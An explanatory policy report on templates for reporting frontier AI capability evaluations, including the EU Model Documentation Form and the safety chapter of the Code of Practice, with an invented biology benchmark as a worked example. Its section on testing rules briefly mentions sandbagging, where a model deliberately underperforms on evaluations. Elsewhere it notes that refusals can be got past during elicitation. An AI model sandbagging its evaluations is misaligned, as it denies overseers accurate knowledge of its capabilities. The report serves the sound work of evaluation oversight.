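# Standardized templates for reporting frontier AI model evaluations

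## What evaluation reports contain and what a template can fix

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, and several of the leading ones report the results with each release. Reporting templates are forms, checklists and data formats that specify what these reports should contain. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes one, the Model Documentation Form. Researchers have proposed another, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Some American states list required contents in law but don't prescribe a form. Much of this work responds to the complaint that developers report similar tests so differently that outsiders struggle to check a single report, let alone compare two.

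### From a test to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Its design starts from a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and which steps now hold them back. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of laboratory skill. If experts believe novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, developers test whether a model could supply that skill.

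LabFix is an invented benchmark of this sort. It has 200 questions, each describing a failed laboratory experiment and asking for the likely cause in a sentence or two. A grader (a person or another AI model) marks each answer right or wrong against a key. The score is the percentage of right answers, so a model that gets 102 questions right scores 51%.

How many questions a model gets right depends heavily on elicitation: the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for the test) and computing power that testers use to bring out its best performance. They might let the model search the scientific literature, or let it try each question five times and keep the best answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single such technique can raise a model's score to that of a significantly larger model. A model trained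 to refuse questions about pathogens will score low even if it could otherwise answer them correctly, and a determined user may find a way past the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep a less restricted version for testing.

A score of 51% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. Suppose fifteen molecular biologists with doctorates averaged 60% on LabFix, and a class of biology undergraduates averaged 35%. The description of the group is important because "expert" could mean a virologist with ten years of laboratory experience or a chemist who has only read about the procedure.

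Developers then compare the score with a threshold, the result or capability level at which they have said they will draw a particular conclusion or act. There is no agreed threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls expert performance a natural line for ruling out risk, because if people using the model stay well below that level, the obstacle still stands. McCaslin and colleagues set the threshold lower in their worked example, at the score of human novices, because they reason that a written test is probably easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. The choice decides the outcome on LabFix, where a model that scores 51% raises no alarm under a threshold of 60% but goes on to further testing under a threshold of 35%.

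Developers publish the results in a public model report, also called a model card or system card, which describes the model and its tests. An evaluation summary is the part of the report that describes a single evaluation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces several from OpenAI's report of November 2026. In one, OpenAI explains that its Bio-Probe test asks the model how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and that the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because OpenAI gives the number, readers can see that a few lucky guesses could shift the score.

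The developer uses the summaries to argue for a conclusion about risk. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biology tests by the conclusion they inform. Some bear on the "High" capability level, some on the more serious "Critical" level, and the rest are "additional informational assessments". In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI concludes that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and it ties its strongest safeguards so far to that finding.

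Developers use a good deal of judgement to get from scores to a conclusion. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Its reasons were that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. When the company reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for its next model, Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it. A template can require a developer to write down its threshold, but it cannot supply one if the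 developer has none.

### The model card and its descendants

These documents descend from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany every released machine-learning model. The card had nine sections, which covered topics such as basic details, intended use, metrics, data, ethical considerations and caveats. A concern at the time was that models made more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face-analysis systems had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and this came out only once the systems were in use. The card therefore called for results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex together. The paper included two worked examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic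 comments. Mitchell and her colleagues hoped that buyers would use the cards to compare candidate models, but they let developers adapt the sections and did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises across the whole product, from data to model to application, so a card for the model alone misses part of it. Frontier developers adopted the names "model card" and "system card" and added material for which the original template had little room, such as tests of what a general-purpose model might do if misused. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model card has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and does not prescribe how to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric.

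The documents also grew, though unevenly. By Turner's count, biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the GPT-6.2 card, which is many times the length Mitchell and her colleagues had in mind for a whole card. Yet Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), found OpenAI's card for that earlier model "pro forma" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

### Heading, field, definition, procedure

A template can standardize a report at four levels.

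The shallowest thing a template can standardize is the heading, the title under which information appears. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. Standard headings would help readers and programs find the right passage, regardless of the passage's quality.

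A field is a single item that a template asks for under a heading, such as the number of test questions. Fields expose omissions that a reader could easily miss in running prose. Dhar and colleagues drew up sample cards for three models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has "N.A" in place of the metric for six of eleven capability benchmarks and in every cell on safety tests and outside risk assessment.

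The unit or definition determines what an answer in the field means. A LabFix score might be the percentage of questions answered correctly or an average that includes partial credit. Even "accuracy" is ambiguous, as McCaslin and colleagues note, because one grader may require an exact match with the answer key while another accepts a near match.

The last component is the measurement procedure: which version of the model the testers ran, what elicitation they used, how many attempts they allowed and who graded the answers. A template can ask developers to describe their procedure, which only adds fields, or it can prescribe one procedure for all of them. STREAM does the former. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently, and that this complicates comparison.

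Two invented reports on LabFix show how much hangs on this last level.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Biological capabilities | Biological capabilities |
| Field | LabFix score | LabFix score |
| Unit | Percentage of 200 questions answered correctly | Percentage of 200 questions answered correctly |
| Score | 51% (102 right) | 66% (132 right) |
| Model version | Release version; refused 50 questions, which counted as wrong | Test version without refusal training |
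| Tools | None | Literature search |
| Attempts per question | One | Five, best answer counted |

The two reports use the same heading, field and unit. With a threshold of 60%, A's model appears to lack expert-level skill and B's appears to have it. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. If each of the 200 questions is an independent trial, the standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1−*p*)/200), or about 3.5 points for A and 3.3 for B. The standard error of the difference is then about 4.9 points, about a third of the gap.

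The gap is real, but it does not show which model has more knowledge. A's model answered only 150 questions and got 68% of them right. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, it would have cleared the threshold and overtaken B's model once someone had got past its refusals. B's figure depends on the five attempts. A model that answers correctly with probability *p* on each independent try has a 1−(1−*p*)⁵ chance of getting at least one of five tries right, which is 67% when *p* is only 20%. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the gain from extra attempts smaller than the formula suggests, but a reader cannot work out how much smaller from the 66%.

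A template could narrow the gap by tightening the definition to "percentage correct on the first attempt, excluding refusals". The definition would then specify part of the procedure, but the tools, prompts and model version would still differ.

Real tests show the same sensitivity. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, covers several variants of one OpenAI model that had the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but different safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early variant with the external content filters switched off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A field for "refusal rate, GPT-6.2 Astra" could accurately contain 100% or a figure near zero, depending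 on the variant tested.

### Complete, comparable, or merely filled in

Completeness is the share of requested fields that a report answers. If a template has 20 fields that apply to LabFix and Developer A answers 18, its report is 90% complete. Some templates, including STREAM, also give credit for a detail that would be dangerous to publish if the developer provides an attestation. This is a statement by an independent body that it has seen the withheld detail.

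Comparability can't be judged from one report alone. Two answers in the same template field are comparable if they measure the same thing closely enough for their difference to be meaningful. Reports A and B could both be 100% complete without their scores being comparable. Completeness still helps, because a reader who can see the refusals and the five attempts knows not to rank the two models by score.

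Superficial compliance, or box-ticking, means filling in a field in a way that meets its wording but tells the reader little. For example, Developer A might answer a question about elicitation by writing that it "used custom fine-tuning and careful prompting". A simple count of answered fields would score that sentence the same as a page of detail. Mamirov and colleagues try to capture the difference by grading each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Automatic checks can miss it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common layer over published test results, acknowledges that accurate but incomplete content passes validation even when it leaves out more central information.

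A report can also be complete, detailed and comparable with others even if LabFix itself is a poor test of the danger. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer can meet the STREAM standard with badly flawed evaluations, as long as it discloses enough for outsiders to find the flaws.

People who work on evaluation reporting hold four broad positions on whether common fields have made developers' disclosures comparable or only put the same headings over different content. Advocates of detailed criteria, including McCaslin and colleagues, think that concrete questions about every evaluation will bring out the facts an outsider needs to judge it. Proponents of shared data records want results in a common machine-readable format, so that software can collect and compare them. Supporters of tiered disclosure, many of them in industry, would publish less and share more with governments or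 trusted evaluators, because some details could help an attacker or expose proprietary methods. Sceptics of fixed forms doubt that any list of fields suits a science that is so new and changes so much, and they expect developers to learn to complete the forms without disclosing much.

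## The EU Model Documentation Form, field by field

The EU's Model Documentation Form has the most official standing of the existing templates. It is part of the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that put models with many possible uses on the EU market. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Oliver and Bommasani attach the Form as an appendix to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* and present it as a way to compile the required information in one place.

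The Form covers what a model is, how its provider made it and how others may use it. It has no field for evaluation results, such as those of Developer A's model on LabFix, the invented biology test.

### The eight groups of fields

The fillable *Model Documentation Form* begins with general information. Providers give their legal name, the model's name, its first release date and the date it reached the EU market. They also list the publicly available versions the Form covers, as there can be several. As evidence of authenticity, they might supply a secure hash, a digital fingerprint of the model file. If the model was modified from an earlier general-purpose model, they name the earlier one.

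Under model properties, providers describe the architecture (the general design of the network) and the main design choices. They tick the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images, and give the maximum size of each. They also report the number of parameters, which are the values learned during training.

The group on distribution and licences covers the channels through which people can get the model, the level of access each gives, and the licence terms. Providers also list any extra assets they release, such as training data or code.

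In the fields on use, a provider can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits. It has the same choice for the AI systems into which others can build the model. One developer could list customer support and translation as intended uses while another lists weapons research and surveillance as prohibited ones. Both answers would be complete, but a reader could not tell from them whether the companies' policies differed. The remaining fields in this group cover the acceptable use policy and the hardware, software and instructions that a customer needs.

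Providers describe the main stages of the training process, the techniques used, what the model is designed to optimize for, and the reasons for the key choices. The Form's sample answer, about 80 words long, describes a model that learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains further on human preferences. That description fits many language models, so a provider that adapted it only lightly would tell the AI Office little about its own model.

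The questions about data take up the most space. Providers tick the types of data and their origins, such as web crawling, user data, or private datasets from third parties. They then describe how they obtained and selected the data, how much there was, what it covered and how they processed it. Two further fields deal with methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including illegal content, and for addressing biases.

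The last two groups concern computing power and energy. Providers report how long training took, how many operations it required, how much energy it used, and how they measured or estimated these figures. For inference (running the finished model), they report only the computation needed for a sample task, because energy use also depends on factors other than the model. They choose the task and describe both it and the hardware. If one developer measures generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and another measures analyzing a batch of images, their figures are not comparable.

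### Ticks, word counts, ranges and "N/A"

Each item has three columns of tick boxes beside it, one for each kind of reader. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. National competent authorities supervise AI products in their own countries, and may need information about a model when a company other than its provider has built a high-risk system on it. Downstream providers are the companies that build such systems. The ticks are pre-printed on the Form, so the model provider does not decide who may see each item.

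The AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers are all entitled to information about the model's architecture, its intended uses and the origins of its data. Only the AI Office and national authorities can see the training process and the energy figures. The technical instructions for integrating the model go only to downstream providers. In principle, downstream providers receive their information without asking, while the authorities receive theirs only after a request from the AI Office.

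Fifteen fields have a recommended length, including 20 words for the architecture, 200 for the intended uses, and 400 each for the design of the training process and measures against unsuitable data. The fifteen add up to about 3,000 words, of which 1,400 concern data. Downstream providers are entitled to fields totaling about 1,100 words. The recommended lengths limit the padding that officials have to read, but 20 words on architecture leaves room for little beyond the general type, such as "a transformer", which most readers could already guess.

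The Form sets different levels of precision for different readers for several quantities. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while other readers get one of eight ranges, from 1–500 million to more than a trillion. The AI Office gets training time in days, while national authorities get a range, such as one to three months. An approximate figure still helps officials supervise a product, and it reveals less about a company's methods.

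Some fields accept "N/A" as an answer, but its meaning varies. Under required hardware, it means that the question does not apply, for instance because customers reach the model over the internet. Under model dependencies, it means that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) wrote "N/A" under the same heading in a different document, its public summary of training data for the Apertus 1.5 models. Under training energy, "N/A" means that the provider could not estimate the amount because a supplier had not given it critical information, and the provider must explain what is missing.

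### What three readers learn about two models

Suppose Developer A trained a model with 62 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, and Developer B trained one with 94 billion parameters on 17 trillion. A common rule of thumb estimates the training computation *C* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For A this gives 6 × (6.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹³), or about 6.0 × 10²⁴ floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For B it gives about 9.6 × 10²⁴. If both developers fill in the Form at the minimum precision, the three readers are entitled to the following:

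| Field | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A: 6.2 × 10¹⁰; B: 9.4 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion for both | 50–100 billion for both |
| Training tokens | A: 1.6 × 10¹³; B: 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ for both | No figure |
| Training computation | A: 6.0 × 10²⁴; B: 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ for both | No figure |
| How the developer estimated the computation | Description | Description | No description |

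The AI Office can see that B used about 60% more computation than A and that B's model has about 50% more parameters. The two models look the same to a national authority and to a downstream provider, which learns only the size range.

Even the AI Office's comparison depends on what the developers counted. Suppose B also spent 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations generating artificial text to train on. The field does not specify whether to include this work. If B includes it, its total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the national authority now sees 10²⁴ for A and 10²⁵ for B. The description of the method should explain the difference if B mentions there that it counted this work.

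The rounding is also ambiguous. National authorities receive the computation "up to its order of magnitude". A developer that used 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations could drop the leading number and report 10²⁴, or round to the nearest power of ten and report 10²⁵. Two companies that used the same amount of computation could therefore appear to differ tenfold.

The Form has a similar problem with size, because it has a field for total parameters but none for active parameters. In some models, only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token, so training and running them takes much less compute than the total suggests. If B's model were of this kind, the rule of thumb would have to use the active number and would give a far lower figure.

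Comparison is easiest where the Form has tick boxes. A regulator could see which of two models accepts images, or which provider trained on user data, and the Form points to shared definitions for the categories of data. But the boxes do not show quantities, so a provider that took 2% of its data from web crawling ticks the same box as one that took 95%.

Article 53 of the AI Act offers a partial remedy. It lets the European Commission adopt detailed rules for measurement and calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", according to the Commission's *Article 53* page (text as of 27 July 2026). The power refers in particular to two points of Annex XI, one of the Act's lists of required information. In the Code's drafts, those points are computing resources and energy. Under the Form, providers describe their own methods only "in the absence of a delegated act", the legal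 name for such rules. A rule on whether to count the generation of artificial data would settle the doubt about B's total.

### Testing data without test results

Several of the data fields cover "training, testing, and validation data". Developers use validation data to make choices while they build a model, and testing data to measure how well the finished model performs. Developers A and B could each reasonably enter LabFix as testing data, describe how they obtained the questions, and state that there are 200 of them about laboratory biology. Neither would have anywhere to put its score or describe how it ran the test. The closest item covers released assets and gives "model evaluation code" as an example.

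This is because the Code splits the information required by two of the AI Act's annexes between its chapters. Oliver and Bommasani state that their chapter covers Section 1 of Annex XI, which lists information for the authorities, and Annex XII, which lists information for downstream providers. They assign Section 2 of Annex XI to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter because it applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Providers of those models also send the AI Office a separate Safety and Security Model Report.

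This division is clear, but it does not quite match the wording of the law. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, unless an exemption applies, to keep technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of ...", and to include "at a minimum" the information in Annex XI. On a plain reading, even the provider of a model with no systemic risk must document its evaluation results for the authorities, yet it could complete every field of the Form without recording any.

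The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and signatories agree to give the AI Office "any additional information" it needs for its work. A careful provider would therefore keep its evaluation results on file with the Form.

The omission may matter more to downstream providers. Under Article 53, they are supposed to receive enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A company building an assistant for hospital pharmacists would learn from the Form that a model accepts images and that its provider recommends it for medical use, but not how often the model misreads a prescription. The company can ask for more, and a signatory should normally provide the necessary information within 14 days. But each company has to know what to ask, and two providers may use different tests to answer the same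 question.

### How the test results dropped out

Earlier versions of the Code did require evaluation results. The law firm guide Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) had no form yet, only a table of required information. The last row, "a description of all tests and test results", applied to all the providers covered by that part of the Code, on the basis of Article 53.

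The Form first appeared in March in Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which moved evaluation into a special group of fields for models with systemic risk. Providers of such models would give their evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and describe their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They could skip anything already in their separate safety report. The final Form omits the whole group, which also covered system architecture and model adaptations such as fine-tuning.

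Avoiding duplication would explain the cut between March and July, since a provider with a full safety report would have had little to add. But it doesn't explain the change between December and March, which removed the only place the Code had given providers of less advanced models to report test results.

Other items changed along the way:

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Form, July 2025 |
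|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | All tests and results | Systemic-risk models only, unless in the safety report | No field |
| Parameters | Total and active numbers | Total number and a range | Total for the AI Office, a range for the others |
| Training computation | One figure | One figure, to two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
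| Training time | Days and hardware hours | Days and hardware days | Days and hardware days for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Sources of data | Share from each source | Tick boxes | Tick boxes |
| Energy | Amount, energy mix, emissions, and owners and locations of the hardware | Amount and method | Amount and method, or "N/A" with an explanation |

The December draft also called for several details that had been dropped by March. These included the names of the web crawlers that gathered the data and how they handled websites' requests not to be crawled. They also included which organizations managed the people who created or labelled data, and the number and locations of those people. The Form requires only a general description of how the provider obtained, selected and annotated its data. Some of the missing detail may appear in the separate public summary of training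 data.

Some changes made the Form more demanding. In the third draft, the fields on the scope and processing of data covered only training data. The final version extends them to testing and validation data, though it omits the test results. The space for describing the design of the training process grew from 200 words to 400, partly because it absorbed a separate field on the relevance of different parameters. The promise to answer downstream providers "in a timely manner" became the 14-day limit, with an allowance for exceptional circumstances.

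The rule on keeping old versions of the documentation became weaker between March and July. The March text required providers to keep them until ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. Under the July text, the ten years start when the model enters the market. For a model on sale from 2026 to 2034, the retention period would therefore end in 2036 instead of 2044.

It is harder to tell who wanted which changes. According to the second draft, hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part. An early consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. The drafters said this feedback led to substantial changes, but their introductory notes do not attribute particular edits to developers, downstream firms or civil society groups. The edits are only indirect evidence of who wanted them. Developers benefited from the shorter list and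 the coarser figures, whether or not they had lobbied for them. Downstream firms gained a deadline but lost the exact parameter counts that the December table would have given them. The final Form leaves out the items on crawlers, data workers and emissions, which groups concerned with copyright, working conditions or the climate had the most obvious reasons to want.

### Who completes the Form and who can read it

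The Form is optional. The Code is voluntary, and even its signatories "may choose" to complete the Form. They do promise to have all the information it lists on record when they put a model on the EU market. A signatory could keep the same information in a document of its own design, which would satisfy the Code but lose the common layout. Some guides blur the difference between recording the information and using the Form. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that the documentation must follow the Form, and Latham & Watkins' commentary *EU AI Act* says that providers must complete it.

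A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act exempts many open-source models from this documentation. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

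In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet the transparency duties by other means.

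Signatories agree to update their documentation when relevant details change, including when they release new versions of the same model. The Form has spaces for the date of the last update and a version number. If a provider changed a model's size or training data, the AI Office could in principle ask for the old and new Forms and compare them. This comparison might be more informative than one between companies, because a single provider is more likely to measure the same way each time.

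Access to the information in the form is limited. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and the chapter's introduction says it may ask only for items that are strictly necessary at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to keep the information secure and to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. Signatories need to publish only contact details for requests, although the Code encourages them to consider releasing more.

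No signatory appears to have published a completed Form. The closest public example may be the documentation for Apertus, a language model that researchers in Switzerland developed with open data and training methods. The legal section of Swiss AI's *Apertus* page has the heading "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice", which suggests documents similar to the Form but does not establish that they include a completed one. The developers are not on the list of signatories, and a model this open may well qualify for the exemption.

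Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data. This is a separate document from the Form, with its own official template, and outsiders can evaluate the completed version. In its *Apertus* (2026) evaluation, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, scored the model's summary at 92.9% for transparency, the highest of any it had assessed. The summary scored 94% for completeness and 86% for clarity. Every field was filled in or marked as not applicable, but some answers included irrelevant material. AIAL published these criticisms with suggestions for improvement. Outsiders cannot evaluate OpenAI's or Google's answers to the Form in the same way unless the companies choose to publish them.

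## Laws that list required contents without fixing a form

The test results missing from the Form go into a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send one to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* lists the report's required contents in detail but provides no form. California and New York laws also name the subjects a developer must cover and let the developer design the document.

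The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This example assumes that the models behind Developer A's and Developer B's LabFix scores, 51% and 66%, both exceed that threshold.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Commitment 7 of the safety chapter, a signatory writes the Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The first part (Measure 7.1) covers the model's general architecture, its capabilities, how the company trained it, how people use it, and how the available versions differ in risk and safeguards. The company also has to specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message). *Requirements for Model Specifications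 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as existing examples of such descriptions.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the risks of release acceptable, and to state what safety margin it has left for problems such as weak elicitation. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. That partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have changed its conclusion, although only the AI Office is sure to see these conditions.

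Measure 7.3 covers the evaluations. A signatory provides all results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It compares the scores with human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and test settings. It also estimates the risks, both with its safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited. Finally, it describes the safeguards and their limitations, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

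Signatories also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and a company that used no outside evaluator must explain why that was justified. Finally, signatories tell the AI Office about developments that could change the wider risks, such as a much more efficient training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

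Signatories should give the AI Office the Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The Office can allow a signatory acting in good faith up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version needs to contain only the reasons for release and the information on wider risks. Officials may therefore have the company's argument without the full test results behind it for the first three weeks after a launch.

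Signatories must update the document when something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a better test that shows the first assessment was wrong. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

### Precise items and open ones

Two developers would give the same kind of answer to a few of these items. Both would supply a system prompt, a list of topics to refuse and, with each update, a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. For every relevant evaluation, both would include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

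The samples may be the most useful of these, because they let officials look past the developer's own description. Developer A's model refused 50 of the 200 LabFix questions. If A picks five questions at random, the chance that none of them is a refusal is

(150/200) × (149/199) × (148/198) × (147/197) × (146/196) ≈ 0.23.

The AI Office would therefore have a 77% chance of seeing at least one refusal, even if A's text never mentioned any. Rarer problems would usually not appear in the sample. If the grader had marked ten of the 200 answers wrongly, for example, five samples would include none of the ten about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

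Most other items leave the format open. Samwald and colleagues allow a company to express its risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or "other adequate formats", and the estimate need not be numerical. One developer could rate the risk of biological misuse "moderate", while another put the chance of an attack at 1–3% and the damage at €100–500 million. Both answers would be acceptable, but nobody could tell from them which model was more dangerous.

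Companies also set their own risk tiers, the levels at which they promise particular safeguards. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Company A could set its next tier at 60% on LabFix and Company B could set its at 80%, and both models would be below their next tiers.

The chapter requires companies to describe much of the measurement procedure for each evaluation, but it does not fix how detailed the description must be. B would have to say something about its literature search and its five attempts per question, but it would not have to report its score on the first attempt, which a reader would need to compare its model with A's. The company also makes the first judgement about which results are relevant and whether a human baseline is applicable.

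Other provisions save work but make it harder to compare documents. Smaller companies may give less detail. Any signatory may refer to its earlier filings, or cover several models in one document if the risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others.

### Rules for the tests themselves

Appendix 3 of the chapter also sets standards for how companies test. It applies to the full risk assessment before release, but not to the lighter checks during development. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test setting, and external validity, meaning it is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside that setting. They must also be reproducible, so that other researchers using the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

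The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each quality, such as using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions, keeping the test questions out of the training data, or having an independent group reproduce the results. These are only examples, so one company could offer a significance test as evidence of rigour while another offers a peer review.

The appendix is stricter on elicitation. Companies must use "state-of-the-art" techniques, which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. They must try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools the model will have in normal use. Testing teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough engineering support to find refusals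 and software bugs that artificially lower scores, and enough time, with 20 business days listed as suitable in most cases.

These rules could change the LabFix results more than adding another reporting field would. A would struggle to justify testing a version that refused so many questions, and testing one without refusals could raise its score above B's.

But the two procedures could differ, because each company writes its own misuse scenarios. Company A might imagine a lone amateur and allow the model one attempt per question without tools. Company B might imagine a small group with a budget and a trained biologist, and allow five attempts with a literature search. Both procedures would match the attackers each company described. Company A would have to add a search tool only if its customers were going to use the model with one.

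Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the chapter's conditions, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The appendix does not require an evaluator that works for several companies to run the same procedure on all their models, though doing so would produce better comparisons than the companies' own tests.

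### What stays on file and what becomes public

Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep additional records and provide them only if the AI Office requests them. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger AI systems, its safeguards, and its evaluations with their "results and strategies". Signatories must retain these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They also record their main decisions on risk and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but can keep this material in separate files until the AI Office requests it.

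The evaluation results therefore appear in both the Safety and Security Model Report and the records, and the chapter does not prescribe a layout for either.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summary of the Safety and Security Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary gives a high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A could therefore comply without publishing its LabFix score.

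### No official template, and one unofficial example

The European Commission's page about the Code has a Word version of the Form with the transparency chapter, but only the text of the safety chapter. Neither the AI Office nor the Signatory Taskforce appears to have issued a template for the Safety and Security Model Report. The Taskforce is a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that tries to make companies apply the Code consistently.

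The Taskforce's discussions in 2026 dealt with how to assess risk, and the published accounts record no decision on what the Safety and Security Model Report should look like. At the third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, members discussed how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. (CADE is a civil society project on digital policy.)

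The fourth meeting was on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a presentation by the AI Office on how data about real-world use can supplement pre-release tests. Members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This guidance may influence which reasons for release the AI Office accepts, but companies can still present those reasons as they like.

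According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance in the meantime. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already provides a detailed checklist for another part of the chapter, explaining how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their staff and governing bodies. The FAQ also suggests that companies that have not signed the Code compare their own measures with those in it, which extends the influence of the chapter's list.

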